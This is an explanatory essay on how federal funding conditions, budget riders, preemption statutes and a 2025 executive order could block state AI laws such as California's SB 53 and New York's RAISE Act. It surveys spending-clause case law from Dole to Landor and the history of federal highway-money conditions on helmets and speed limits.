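# Federal Funding Conditions and Budget Bills as Ways to Block State AI Laws

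## How can the federal government stop states from regulating a technology?

In the United States, the federal government and the states can both regulate the same industry, and a company ordinarily has to obey both. The states have a general authority, called the police power, to protect public health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers listed in the Constitution, though its power over interstate commerce reaches most of the economy. States often write the first rules for a new technology, and Congress decides later whether the country needs a single national rule.

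Artificial intelligence has followed that pattern so far. Congress has passed no general AI statute, while several states have passed their own AI laws. Since 2025 President Donald Trump and Republican members of Congress have tried to stop those laws through a ban on enforcement, terms on federal grants, provisions in budget and defense bills, and an executive order. By late November 2026 none of these efforts had produced a statute overriding state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

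### The state laws at stake

The most prominent of these laws apply to "frontier" developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. In *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Charlie Bullock (2025) considers it a light burden because every frontier developer already writes and publishes the kind of safety protocols it requires.

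New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027.

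State laws on frontier AI developers conflict less than Trump and other advocates of federal action suggest when they complain of a "patchwork" of state rules. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 while objecting that the draft lacked specificity, and she signed amendments in 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Other state AI laws, on subjects from deepfakes to therapy chatbots, vary much more.

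### Preemption

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land", and judges must follow it over any contrary state law. Lawyers call this preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, distinguishes express from implied preemption.

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that it is displacing state law. For example, the Airline Deregulation Act forbids states to enact or enforce laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Implied preemption occurs when no such clause covers the state law, but a court concludes from the structure and purpose of a federal statute that Congress meant to displace it. Usually this is because the two laws conflict, either because a company cannot comply with both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Courts also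 infer preemption where federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does with nuclear safety.

In all these cases, judges look for Congress's purpose. They have sometimes presumed that Congress does not mean to override states in matters that states have traditionally governed, unless it makes that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, as the many counterexamples in the primer show, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to express preemption clauses. Congress can also include a savings clause in a statute, which names the kinds of state law that survive.

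Implied preemption has little reach over state AI laws because few federal AI rules exist for them to contradict. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, nonetheless sought comment on a proposed policy statement under which a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act would be preempted wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* explains that agencies can interpret statutes but cannot preempt state law without one.

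### What Congress may not order

Congress can override a state's law, but it cannot tell the state's legislature what to enact. The Supreme Court explained this distinction most fully in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal statute made it unlawful for most states to authorize sports gambling. In 2014 New Jersey repealed part of its prohibition so that casinos and racetracks could take bets. The NCAA, the college sports association, and other leagues sued, and New Jersey argued that Congress had no power to dictate what the state's laws say.

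Seven justices agreed with New Jersey. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) recounts, the Court had already held in 1992 that Congress could not force states either to take ownership of radioactive waste or to regulate it on federal terms. In 1997 it held that Congress could not make state officers run background checks on handgun buyers. The leagues argued that those cases involved orders to act, while the gambling statute only prohibited certain state actions. The Court called that distinction "empty" because Congress is giving orders to a state legislature either way. The ban on such federal orders to state governments is called the anti-commandeering rule.

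Congress may still regulate private people and companies, and the Supremacy Clause then overrides any state law that conflicts with the federal one. Jared Riggs, in *Moratoria After Murphy*, illustrates the difference with marijuana. Federal law makes possession a crime, so a state cannot make it fully legal, but no state has to punish anyone for it. The gambling provision did the opposite, requiring states to keep their own penalties for betting while imposing no federal ones.

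A federal ban on state AI laws is legally difficult when no federal AI rules replace them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium under which no state "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. An essay in Tech Policy Press called the moratorium legally dubious, comparing it with the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a 1998 ban on certain state taxes. Some scholars think even that narrow ban would fail under *Murphy*, so the essay argues that a ban across a vast and poorly defined area of state authority looks even more vulnerable.

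Riggs disagrees, although he thinks that such a ban would be bad policy. He points out that the Airline Deregulation Act is also phrased as a command to states, yet the *Murphy* Court approved of it, reading it as giving airlines a right to be free of certain state laws. An AI moratorium could give AI companies the same kind of right. Critics reply that preemption needs a federal regulatory scheme behind it, and a sentence in *Murphy* does describe preemption as resulting from federal laws that regulate private conduct. Riggs concedes that historical practice favors the critics, but he finds no Supreme Court decision that struck down an express preemption clause because it lacked such a scheme. He also argues that if Congress repealed the labeling duties in a valid drug-labeling law but kept its preemption clause, the repeal would hardly turn the clause into an order to state legislatures.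 Riggs's argument is stronger given the Court's own airline example, though the airline statute sat alongside a good deal of federal aviation law, and no court has ruled on a moratorium of this kind. He advises Congress to avoid the doubt by drafting the ban as an immunity for companies.

### The funding condition

Congress can avoid the commandeering problem by using its spending power to offer a state money on the condition that the state does, or refrains from doing, something Congress could not order. If the state turns down the money, its law stays in force and companies must still obey it. The Supreme Court limits these offers, mainly by asking whether Congress stated the condition clearly, whether the condition relates to the purpose of the money, and whether the sum is so large that the state has no real choice.

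The money at the center of the AI dispute comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to places without it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, runs the program and in June 2023 allocated a share to each of 56 states and territories. In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the rules and withdrew its approval for any use other than building networks. That left no settled use for roughly $21 billion in "non-deployment" funds, the money remaining after states' planned construction.

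Every state has a share of BEAD money, so a condition on that money applies to all of them, but it does not put equal pressure on each. Bullock quotes Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who observed during the 2025 moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to go without it and keep enforcing their laws. Those two states have frontier AI laws, so a funding condition may have the least effect on the laws that the largest AI developers care about most.

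### One state law under four instruments

Suppose a state passes a law requiring every developer of a large AI model to publish a safety plan and fining those that don't $1 million.

Under a direct federal ban on enforcement, the law stays in the state's code because Congress cannot make the legislature repeal it, but the state can no longer enforce it. If the state attorney general sues a developer that has published nothing, the developer cites the federal statute and the judge dismisses the case. The state has no choice and receives nothing in return. If the ban lasts ten years, the attorney general can enforce the law again when the ban ends.

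The wording of a federal ban determines which state laws it blocks. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. A new state safety-plan law would fall under risk transparency. The bill's savings clauses would spare other laws, such as protections for minors and rules for businesses that only use AI. In November 2026, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Someone would then have to decide whether the safety-plan law demanded more of developers than the federal rule, and the law would survive if it did.

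The result would be less certain if Congress required a federal safety plan without writing a preemption clause. A developer can publish two plans, so it could not easily argue that complying with both laws was impossible. It would instead have to persuade a judge that the state requirement obstructed Congress's purpose.

A grant condition leaves the choice with the state. Suppose Congress offers a state $300 million for broadband if it promises not to enforce its AI laws. If the state declines, it loses the money, and developers must still follow its laws, such as a requirement to publish a safety plan. If it accepts, its attorney general stops bringing cases under those laws. The federal government usually responds to a broken promise by withholding the money or demanding it back, so a later legislature could decide to give up the grant and resume enforcement. Because states can respond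 differently to the same offer, a condition may preserve much of the variation in state laws that a ban would remove.

A rider is a policy provision that Congress attaches to a bill on another subject. This affects how the provision passes, but its effect on a state depends on its content. A ban would block enforcement of the safety-plan law, while a grant condition would leave the state free to refuse. Provisions in an annual spending bill normally expire with the fiscal year, at the end of September, unless Congress makes clear that they should last, so a ban in such a bill might suspend the law for less than twelve months.

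Signing an executive order does not itself change the safety-plan law. The order Trump signed on December 11, 2025 does not have the force of law and depends on federal agencies to carry it out, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). Trump told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allows, to withhold non-deployment BEAD funds from the states that have them. Whether a president can add such a condition without Congress is disputed. Trump also told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws.

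The immediate danger to the safety-plan law, then, is a Justice Department lawsuit. With no federal AI statute to cite, the department can argue that the law violates the dormant commerce clause, the doctrine under which courts strike down state laws that discriminate against interstate trade or burden it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. The safety-plan law does not discriminate, because it treats developers inside and outside the state alike. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a judge could still strike it down if its burden on commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, but publishing a document is a small burden. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California animal-welfare law despite its effects on pork producers nationwide.

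The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that companies can now adapt their products state by state. That point applies less to safety plans, because each plan describes a model that people use everywhere. Bullock still expects the best-known state AI laws to survive a challenge of this kind, and his reading is consistent with *Ross*.

A state may yield to a lawsuit before a court rules. Elon Musk's AI company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based on notifying consumers. EPIC said that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The timing does not prove that the lawsuits caused the change, and Colorado's legislature had amended the act before.

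### The 60-vote threshold

A ban, a grant condition and a rider all require an act of Congress, which is harder to pass in the Senate than in the House. Senators can prolong debate on an ordinary bill indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 of the 100 votes. Republicans held 53 seats in 2025, so a bill to override state AI laws needed at least seven non-Republican votes even if every Republican supported it.

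Through reconciliation, a special budget procedure, the Senate can pass a bill by simple majority if its contents are genuinely budgetary. A plain ban on state AI laws neither raises nor spends federal money, so a majority party has a reason to write the ban as a condition on funding such as a broadband grant, which at least concerns federal money.

Annual spending and defense bills still need 60 Senate votes to end debate. They are attractive because Congress has to pass them in some form, so a senator who blocks one over an AI provision also holds up money for federal agencies or authority for the military. The executive order followed failed efforts to attach a moratorium to such bills, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, 2025). In the most recent attempt, earlier that month, Republican lawmakers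 tried to put AI preemption into the annual defense bill, LAist reported. Any of these bills must also pass the House, where Democrats take the majority in January 2027.

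## When may Congress attach conditions to money it gives states?

Congress's power to attach conditions to state funding comes from the first item in the Constitution's list of congressional powers, which allows it to "lay and collect Taxes" to pay the country's debts and provide for its "common Defence and general Welfare". The clause does not mention grants to states or conditions on them. The Supreme Court has set the limits, mostly since 1936, and has enforced some far more often than others.

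### Paying for what Congress cannot order

The founders disagreed about how far the spending power went. James Madison thought Congress could spend only to carry out its other listed powers, such as regulating interstate commerce. Alexander Hamilton thought it could spend on anything that served the general welfare. The Court sided with Hamilton in *United States v. Butler* (1936), a case about a New Deal program that paid farmers to plant less.

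The Court still struck down the farm program in 1936. It believed that only states could regulate farming, and it saw the payments as a way to buy farmers' obedience to rules Congress had no power to impose. The Court soon took a much broader view of Congress's power over commerce, and a similar program would probably survive today. Hamilton's reading of the spending power has remained the law.

A year later, in *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), the Court considered whether an offer of money could amount to force. Congress had taxed employers' payrolls but let employers subtract up to 90 percent of the tax if they paid into a state unemployment fund that met federal standards. Employers in states without such a fund owed the full tax to the federal government. An Alabama company argued that the tax forced states to pass unemployment laws. The Court upheld the tax by five votes to four.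 Justice Benjamin Cardozo accepted that at some point "pressure turns into compulsion", but warned that treating every temptation as coercion would "plunge the law in endless difficulties".

*Oklahoma v. Civil Service Commission* (1947) came closer to the modern dispute because the condition concerned something Congress could not order directly. The Hatch Act restricted political activity by state officials whose jobs were partly funded by federal money. A member of Oklahoma's highway commission violated the restriction, and the federal Civil Service Commission told the state to remove him or lose some of its highway money. The Court agreed that the federal government had no power over the political activities of state officials as such, but held that it could set the terms of its own grants. The Court treated Oklahoma's refusal to remove the official as proof that the state had a choice.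 The same freedom to refuse is why a funding condition does not violate the anti-commandeering rule.

### The drinking-age case

The leading modern case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold some federal highway money from any state where people under 21 could lawfully buy alcohol or possess it in public. South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, sued. It relied mainly on the Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition and gave states broad control over alcohol.

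The Court upheld the statute seven to two. Chief Justice William Rehnquist did not decide whether Congress could set a national drinking age directly, because he thought the condition was valid even if it could not. He drew four limits on funding conditions from earlier cases and considered a fifth, coercion, separately. Courts still apply these limits. The Congressional Research Service (2026) listed clear notice, relatedness and the bar on coercion among them.

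A state's agreement to a condition does not excuse Congress from the other limits. The Court said so explicitly in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), its most recent major ruling on the spending power. Justice Neil Gorsuch compared a condition that breaks one of those limits to an illegal contract, which a court will not enforce even if both sides signed it freely.

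### General welfare

Congress must spend for the general welfare, but the Court leaves it almost entirely to Congress to decide what that means. In *Dole*, the Court was satisfied by Congress's finding that differing drinking ages were a national problem because they encouraged young people to drive across state lines to drink. A presidential commission had reached the same conclusion. Rehnquist noted that the Court had questioned whether judges could enforce the general welfare requirement at all.

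The Supreme Court has never struck down a grant to states for failing this requirement. Supporters of a condition on AI laws could probably satisfy it by finding that differing state rules slow a nationally important industry.

### Clear notice

Congress must state a condition unambiguously, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The classic case is *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981). A 1975 federal statute gave states money to care for people with developmental disabilities, and one section declared that those people had a right to appropriate treatment in the least restrictive setting. Residents of Pennhurst, a Pennsylvania institution where living conditions were terrible, sued to enforce that right. The Court held that the section only expressed a federal preference, because Congress had not plainly told states that they had to pay for such treatment as a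 condition of the grant.

The reason for the rule comes from contract law. In *Pennhurst* the Court described spending legislation as "much in the nature of a contract", under which states agree to federal terms in return for federal money. Judges read ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them, and Congress writes the terms of a grant.

Clear notice is the limit courts enforce most often, usually by reading the condition narrowly, which leaves the statute in force. In *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* (2022), for example, a deaf and blind woman sued a physical therapy clinic that had refused to provide a sign-language interpreter. The Supreme Court held that she could not recover damages for emotional distress, because a business taking federal money had no clear notice that it might have to pay them. Federal appeals courts have also relied on this rule against a 2021 condition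 that barred states from using pandemic aid to offset tax cuts.

The Court limited the rule in *Bennett v. Kentucky Department of Education* (1985), when it let the federal government recover education money that Kentucky had misspent, although the state complained that the program's requirements were unclear. The Court reasoned that Congress could not settle in advance every question about how a large program would apply, and that the state could have asked. A state therefore needs clear notice that a condition exists and what it broadly requires, but one doubtful application doesn't excuse it from the condition. For a condition on AI laws, the definition of AI would matter a great deal, because a state would need to know which of its laws it was promising not to enforce.

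### Relatedness

A condition must also have some connection to the purpose of the money. Rehnquist stated this limit cautiously in *Dole*, writing that earlier cases had only "suggested (without significant elaboration)" that an unrelated condition might be illegitimate.

Rehnquist easily found a connection between highways and the drinking age. Congress pays for highways partly so that people can travel safely between states, and different drinking ages gave young people a reason to drink in a neighboring state and drive home drunk. South Dakota had also conceded, as he read its brief, that the condition was related to a national concern.

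In her dissent in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted the rule but called the majority's use of it "cursory and unconvincing". She disputed that the state had conceded the point, since its lawyer had said little more than that he was not prepared to argue it. She also thought the condition fitted its supposed purpose badly, because it stopped teenagers from drinking even when they had no plans to drive and did not affect most drunk drivers. She cited a senator's figure that 84 percent of alcohol-related highway deaths occurred among people over 21.

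O'Connor's larger worry was that almost anything affects highways. Congress could tell a state to move its capital, she wrote, on the theory that government offices should be near an interstate, or far from one to reduce traffic. The federal government's lawyer had conceded at oral argument that Congress could not use a grant to make a state adopt a one-chamber legislature, but she did not see how the majority's reasoning would prevent it.

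O'Connor proposed a firmer test, taken from a brief by the National Conference of State Legislatures. A true condition specifies how the state should spend the federal money. Anything beyond that is regulation, valid only if Congress could have imposed it under one of its other powers. Under her test, the Hatch Act condition in the Oklahoma case passes because it concerned an official whose work federal money helped finance. Congress could also require that a highway built with its money be safe. But a drinking age is a rule about "who shall be able to drink liquor", and she thought the Twenty-first Amendment left that to the states.

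The majority's answer was narrower than it first appears. Rehnquist described the drinking age as directly related to one of the main purposes of highway spending, so the condition would have passed a fairly demanding test. In a footnote he declined to decide whether a less direct connection would be enough, because South Dakota had not asked for a stricter rule. The Court has never settled the question, and it has never struck down a condition that Congress placed on a grant to states for being unrelated. (Conditions that agencies add without Congress raise further problems, and judges have been less forgiving of those.)

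The outcome therefore depends largely on how broadly a judge describes the purpose of the money. Highway spending serves both safe travel and economic growth, but a court that accepts economic growth as the purpose of a grant would have trouble finding any business regulation unrelated to it. O'Connor's test avoids this problem because it depends on how the state spends the money. But her test would call into question conditions that Congress has long placed on grants and that go well beyond how the money is used. She could uphold some of those only under another of Congress's powers. Relying on another power also matters for AI, because Congress could use its commerce power to regulate AI companies but not to give orders to state legislatures.

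### Other constitutional bars

Congress may not use a grant to get a state to violate the Constitution. Rehnquist gave the examples of grants conditioned on a state discriminating invidiously or inflicting cruel and unusual punishment.

South Dakota had argued for a much broader limit. If the Twenty-first Amendment prevented Congress from setting a drinking age, the state said, Congress could not use money to get the same result. The Court rejected this argument, relying on *Butler* and the Oklahoma case, because South Dakota would not violate anyone's constitutional rights by raising its drinking age.

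The Supreme Court enforces this limit when a condition infringes individual rights. In 2013 it struck down a requirement that private groups receiving federal money to fight HIV adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the First Amendment protects their right not to endorse the government's views. The limit probably wouldn't help a state that opposes a condition on AI laws, because states are free not to regulate AI companies, and promising not to do so wouldn't require a state to violate the Constitution.

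### Coercion

Cardozo's warning about coercion had no practical effect for 75 years. In *Dole*, South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of the money available under certain highway programs. Rehnquist called this "relatively mild encouragement" and dismissed the coercion argument as "more rhetoric than fact". South Dakota pointed to the number of states that had raised their drinking ages, but Rehnquist replied that a condition does not become unconstitutional because it works. *South Dakota v. Dole*, a Center for the Study of Federalism entry written before 2012, reported that the Court had not struck down any federal statute under the *Dole* test.

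That changed with *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the challenge to the Affordable Care Act. Medicaid, the joint federal and state health program for poor people, had covered certain groups since 1965, including poor families with children and people who were elderly, blind or disabled. The 2010 act required states to cover nearly all adults under 65 with incomes up to 133 percent of the poverty line. The federal government would pay almost all the cost of the new coverage, but a state that refused could lose all its Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered.

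Seven justices found this coercive. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for three of them, called the threat to states' Medicaid funding "a gun to the head" and "economic dragooning". He contrasted it with *Dole*, in which South Dakota had risked less than half of one percent of its budget. Medicaid made up over 20 percent of the average state's budget, and federal money paid for between 50 and 83 percent of that, so a state that refused the expansion risked losing over 10 percent of its budget.

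Roberts first asked whether the condition governed the use of the money. Congress can normally require a state to spend a grant as Congress intended, because that is how it ensures that the money serves the general welfare. Under the Medicaid expansion, however, states that refused to take part could lose separate, much older funding. Roberts treated such conditions as a way to press states to accept new policies, and only then asked whether the pressure was too great.

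The main dispute was therefore whether the expansion was a separate program. Roberts thought it was, because Congress had turned a program for particular groups of needy people into part of a plan for universal coverage and had given the new coverage its own funding rules. The Medicaid statute had always reserved Congress's right to amend it, but he did not think a state joining in the 1960s could have foreseen this kind of change. The coercion ruling thus also draws on clear notice, since Congress had changed the bargain after states had built their health systems around it.

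Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined on this point by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, considered Medicaid a single program that Congress had expanded many times. She pointed out that Congress could have repealed Medicaid and enacted a larger version the next day, and no one would have a right to the old money, so it made little sense to her that Congress could not do the same thing in one step. Roberts answered that repeal would be far from easy, because it would open every part of the program to political argument. That is a fair point about politics but an odd basis for a constitutional rule, and Ginsburg's objection remains the best argument against treating old and new money differently.

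The other four justices who found coercion (Antonin Scalia, Anthony Kennedy, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito) relied more heavily on Medicaid's size. Congress had also made no other arrangement for covering poor people in states that refused, which suggested to them that it had not expected any state to be able to refuse. They would have struck down the whole expansion. A different majority let the expansion go ahead but barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money from states that declined to expand, according to *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (Teaching American History). Without that threat, several states declined, and Texas and Florida had still not joined in 2025.

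There is no fixed line between half of one percent and 10 percent of a state's budget at which a threatened loss of funds becomes coercive. Roberts expressly refused to draw one, saying only that the Medicaid threat was beyond it. For a state with an annual budget of $50 billion, the loss in *Dole* would be under $250 million and the loss in the Medicaid case over $5 billion. A one-time broadband grant of $300 million would be 0.6 percent of that budget even if it all arrived in one year, much closer to *Dole*. The Congressional Research Service, in *Medicaid and Federal Grant Conditions After NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), observed that few federal programs come near Medicaid's size, so the ruling might have little effect on other grants.

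The percentage may not be the whole test, however. Under Roberts's reasoning, a state has its best argument when Congress threatens money the state already receives for one purpose to make it agree to something else. A state can more easily refuse new money offered on new terms, because refusing leaves it no worse off than before. A sponsor who wants an AI condition to survive in court therefore has a reason to attach it to new money, even though threatening existing grants would put more pressure on states.

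### Is a funding condition a contract or a law?

If a state accepts a federal grant, promises not to enforce its AI laws, and then sues a developer under one of them, the federal government can stop the payments. It is less clear that the developer can use the state's promise to have the case dismissed. If the condition is federal law, it might override the state law under the Supremacy Clause while the grant lasts. If it is only a term of an agreement between the two governments, the state has broken the agreement, but its law still binds the developer.

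Justice Thomas has argued most forcefully for the contract view. In *Health and Hospital Corporation of Marion County v. Talevski* (2023), the Court let the family of a nursing-home resident sue a county-owned home for violating terms attached to Medicaid money. Thomas dissented, arguing that a spending statute has no binding force until someone accepts it. If it bound states by its own force, he reasoned, Congress would be giving orders to state governments, which the anti-commandeering rule forbids. In his view, spending statutes comply with that rule only because they are offers, and a state that accepts one takes on a contractual duty. The legal scholar David Engdahl had defended a similar theory in 2007. According to an article in The New Republic, lawyers first tried the theory about 25 years ago in suits over Medicaid. A federal judge in Michigan accepted it in 2001, but an appeals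 court reversed the decision the next year.

The argument has more force when the state never accepted the money, which was the difficulty in *Moyle v. United States* (2024). A federal statute requires hospitals that take Medicare money to give emergency patients stabilizing treatment, and the Biden administration argued that this sometimes meant an abortion that Idaho had made a crime. Many hospitals are private, and Idaho had not agreed to the terms on their behalf. *Preemption Via the Spending Power in the Idaho Abortion Case* (2024), a post on the legal blog Dorf on Law, explains the reasoning behind Justice Alito's questions at the hearing. On that reasoning, the clear notice requirement protects a state that is giving up some of its power, so it would be strange if a state could lose that power through someone else's agreement.

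The Prolife Center at the University of St. Thomas (2024) also argued, in a brief supporting Idaho, that any preemptive effect of spending legislation depends on the state's consent. A group of states went further in a brief published by the Alaska Department of Law (2024), arguing that the Supremacy Clause applies to federal law and not to grant conditions at all. The Court dismissed the case without deciding the issue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett called it a "difficult and consequential argument", according to Dorf on Law's *The Idaho Abortion Case That Wasn't* (2024). Alito (2024), dissenting in *Moyle v. United States*, doubted that the federal government could use hospitals' agreements to displace Idaho's law.

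The opposing view is that funding conditions are federal law like any other. Congress passes a spending statute and the president signs it, and the Constitution makes federal laws supreme without an exception for those that involve money. Supporters of this view accept that the conditions apply to a state only if it takes the money, but they think the conditions are still law. They also argue that a state that chose to accept the conditions can hardly complain of commandeering.

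The Court's older cases mostly support them. In *Lawrence County v. Lead-Deadwood School District* (1985), Congress had paid counties containing federal land, which is exempt from local property tax, and let them spend the money on any governmental purpose. South Dakota passed a law requiring its counties to divide the money the same way as their ordinary tax revenue, which would have sent much of it to schools. Lawrence County refused. The Supreme Court held that the federal statute displaced the state law, even though it was the county that had accepted the money and the state objected.

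Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson listed four other cases of this kind in her *Landor* dissent. In *Townsend v. Swank* (1971), for example, the Court held that Illinois could not deny welfare to college students whom the federal program covered. In *Dalton v. Little Rock Family Planning Services* (1996), it held that federal Medicaid rules overrode an Arkansas ban on public funding of abortions where the two conflicted. She noted that ordinary contracts presumably cannot preempt state law, but spending legislation has preempted it for decades.

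These cases are good evidence against the strict contract view, but they do not show that a grant can displace every state law Congress names. In all three, the federal statute governed federal money or a program the money supported. A promise not to enforce AI laws in return for broadband money would concern the state's treatment of private companies that might have nothing to do with the grant. The Supreme Court has never held that a grant can displace state law in that situation.

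The Court's two latest rulings have moved toward the contract view. *Medina v. Planned Parenthood South Atlantic* (2025) arose after South Carolina excluded Planned Parenthood from its Medicaid program. Under federal law, Medicaid patients may use any qualified provider, and a patient sued to enforce that term. The Court held 6–3 that Congress had not clearly given patients a right they could enforce in court. Gorsuch wrote that when a state breaks a condition, the usual remedy is for the federal government to cut off funding. Law professor Steve Vladeck, in *166. Medina, 42 U.S.C. § 1983, and the Spending Clause*, criticized what he saw as a troubling new presumption about spending statutes and found Thomas's separate opinion even more alarming.

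*Landor* followed in June 2026. Damon Landor, a Rastafarian who had not cut his hair for almost 20 years, arrived at a Louisiana prison with a copy of a court decision protecting his right to keep it. By his account, a guard threw the decision away, and officers handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head. He sued them personally under a federal statute that attaches religious protections to prison funding. The Court ruled against him, again by six votes to three, because a spending statute can impose liability only on those who knowingly agree to it, and Louisiana had accepted the federal terms but the officers had not.

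Gorsuch's reasoning was broader than the dispute over damages. Congress's "power to spend money does not include the power to regulate", he wrote, and a spending statute "does not carry independent regulatory force". In *Dole*, he explained, Congress had paid states to regulate drinking under their own powers and had not regulated it itself. Jackson, joined by Sotomayor and Justice Elena Kagan, answered that the spending power is "a power to legislate, not merely to negotiate". She argued that earlier cases had used the contract comparison to demand clarity from Congress, and that the majority had turned it into a new limit on congressional power. She also had a point about consistency, since Gorsuch joined a 2022 opinion that called the comparison an imperfect way to interpret spending statutes.

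The majority did not overrule *Lawrence County* or the other preemption cases, and it did not need to discuss them. Emily McConnell, in *The Conditions of Federal Funding After Landor* (2026), nevertheless thinks the majority's reasoning reaches well beyond prisons, and the Congressional Research Service, in *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), expects it to affect how courts read other spending statutes. Preempting state law through a grant to a private company now looks especially doubtful where the state has agreed to nothing. A state that takes the money itself has consented, so its position is weaker, but a developer would still have to show that the state clearly agreed to let private parties rely on its promise.

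Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by drafting the condition differently. Gorsuch suggested that Congress could have made Louisiana's funding depend on the state passing a law allowing suits against prison officers. By the same reasoning, Congress could offer money only to states that pass their own moratorium. A developer could then rely on state law in a state court, and no judge would have to decide whether the federal condition was a contract or a law. The protection would last only as long as the state kept its statute.

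## What did conditions on highway money achieve?

Since the 1960s Congress has repeatedly told states to pass a traffic law or lose part of their federal highway money. The best-known conditions concern motorcycle helmets, a 55 mph speed limit, a drinking age of 21 and a blood-alcohol limit of 0.08 percent for drivers. In each case nearly every state passed the law while the money was at risk. Congress later dropped the helmet and speed-limit penalties, and what states did next is evidence of how many wanted those laws for their own sake.

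### Motorcycle helmets

Before 1966, no state required motorcyclists to wear helmets. Under the Highway Safety Act of that year, the federal government set standards for state safety programs, and in 1967 it told states to require helmets for all riders. A state that refused risked losing 10 percent of its federal highway construction money and all its federal highway-safety money, according to Livingston's *A Case for Helmet Use*.

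*Evaluation of Motorcycle Helmet Law Repeal In Arkansas and Texas* (Preusser, Hedlund and Ulmer, 2000) reports that 22 states had helmet laws by the end of 1967 and 47 had them by 1975. The laws were contentious from the start. Illinois repealed its law in 1969 after the state's highest court held it unconstitutional, and Michigan repealed its law and then passed it again a year later.

In 1975 the secretary of transportation prepared to withhold highway money from the three states without a helmet law covering all motorcycle riders (California, Illinois and Utah). Congress responded by removing the secretary's power to impose the penalty, which the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) dates to 1976. By 1978, 25 states had repealed their helmet laws or limited them to young riders, usually those under 18.

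About half the states that complied gave up the full requirement within roughly two years of the penalty's end. Some of the others may have kept it only because their legislatures had not got around to repeal, but no state had a helmet law before the federal requirement, so a decade of pressure did leave a lasting change. About half the states still require helmets for all riders.

The repeals had little to do with whether the laws worked. Preusser and colleagues cite a 1991 review by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), of 20 studies comparing death rates with and without laws requiring all riders to wear helmets. Most found rates 20 to 40 percent lower with the laws.

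Congress tried again in 1991 with gentler terms. It offered extra grants to states that had both helmet and seat-belt laws, and it moved some highway construction money into safety programs in states that lacked either one. A state that refused kept the money but had less choice about how to spend it. Maryland passed a helmet law for all riders in 1992, but no other state did so in the rest of the decade. In fiscal 1995, 23 states that had seat-belt laws but no helmet law for all riders accepted the transfer.

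Congress repealed the helmet part of that penalty in November 1995, and Arkansas and Texas dropped their helmet laws for most adults in 1997. Preusser and colleagues found that helmet use fell from 97 percent in both states to 52 percent in Arkansas and 66 percent in Texas by May 1998. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths among motorcycle drivers rose 21 percent in Arkansas (from 19 to 23) and 31 percent in Texas (from 101 to 132), though the Arkansas numbers are small.

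### The 55 mph speed limit

Congress created the national speed limit on January 2, 1974, during the Arab oil embargo, to save fuel. The penalty was much harsher than the one for helmets. The transportation secretary could not approve any federal highway project in a state with a higher limit, according to *National Maximum Speed Limit* (1983), a memo John Roberts wrote as a White House lawyer, long before his Medicaid ruling. Every state complied. Nevada was the last, in 1975, according to Time.

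It was easier for states to pass the law than for their police to make drivers obey it. Several states set the fine for speeding as low as $5, according to Governing's *Slow To Toe The Dui Line* (2003). In 1975 the Nevada Legislature considered a bill to limit the penalty for breaking the federally required limit and keep violations off drivers' point records. GAO reported in 1977 that the transportation secretary believed the department was "virtually powerless to achieve compliance".

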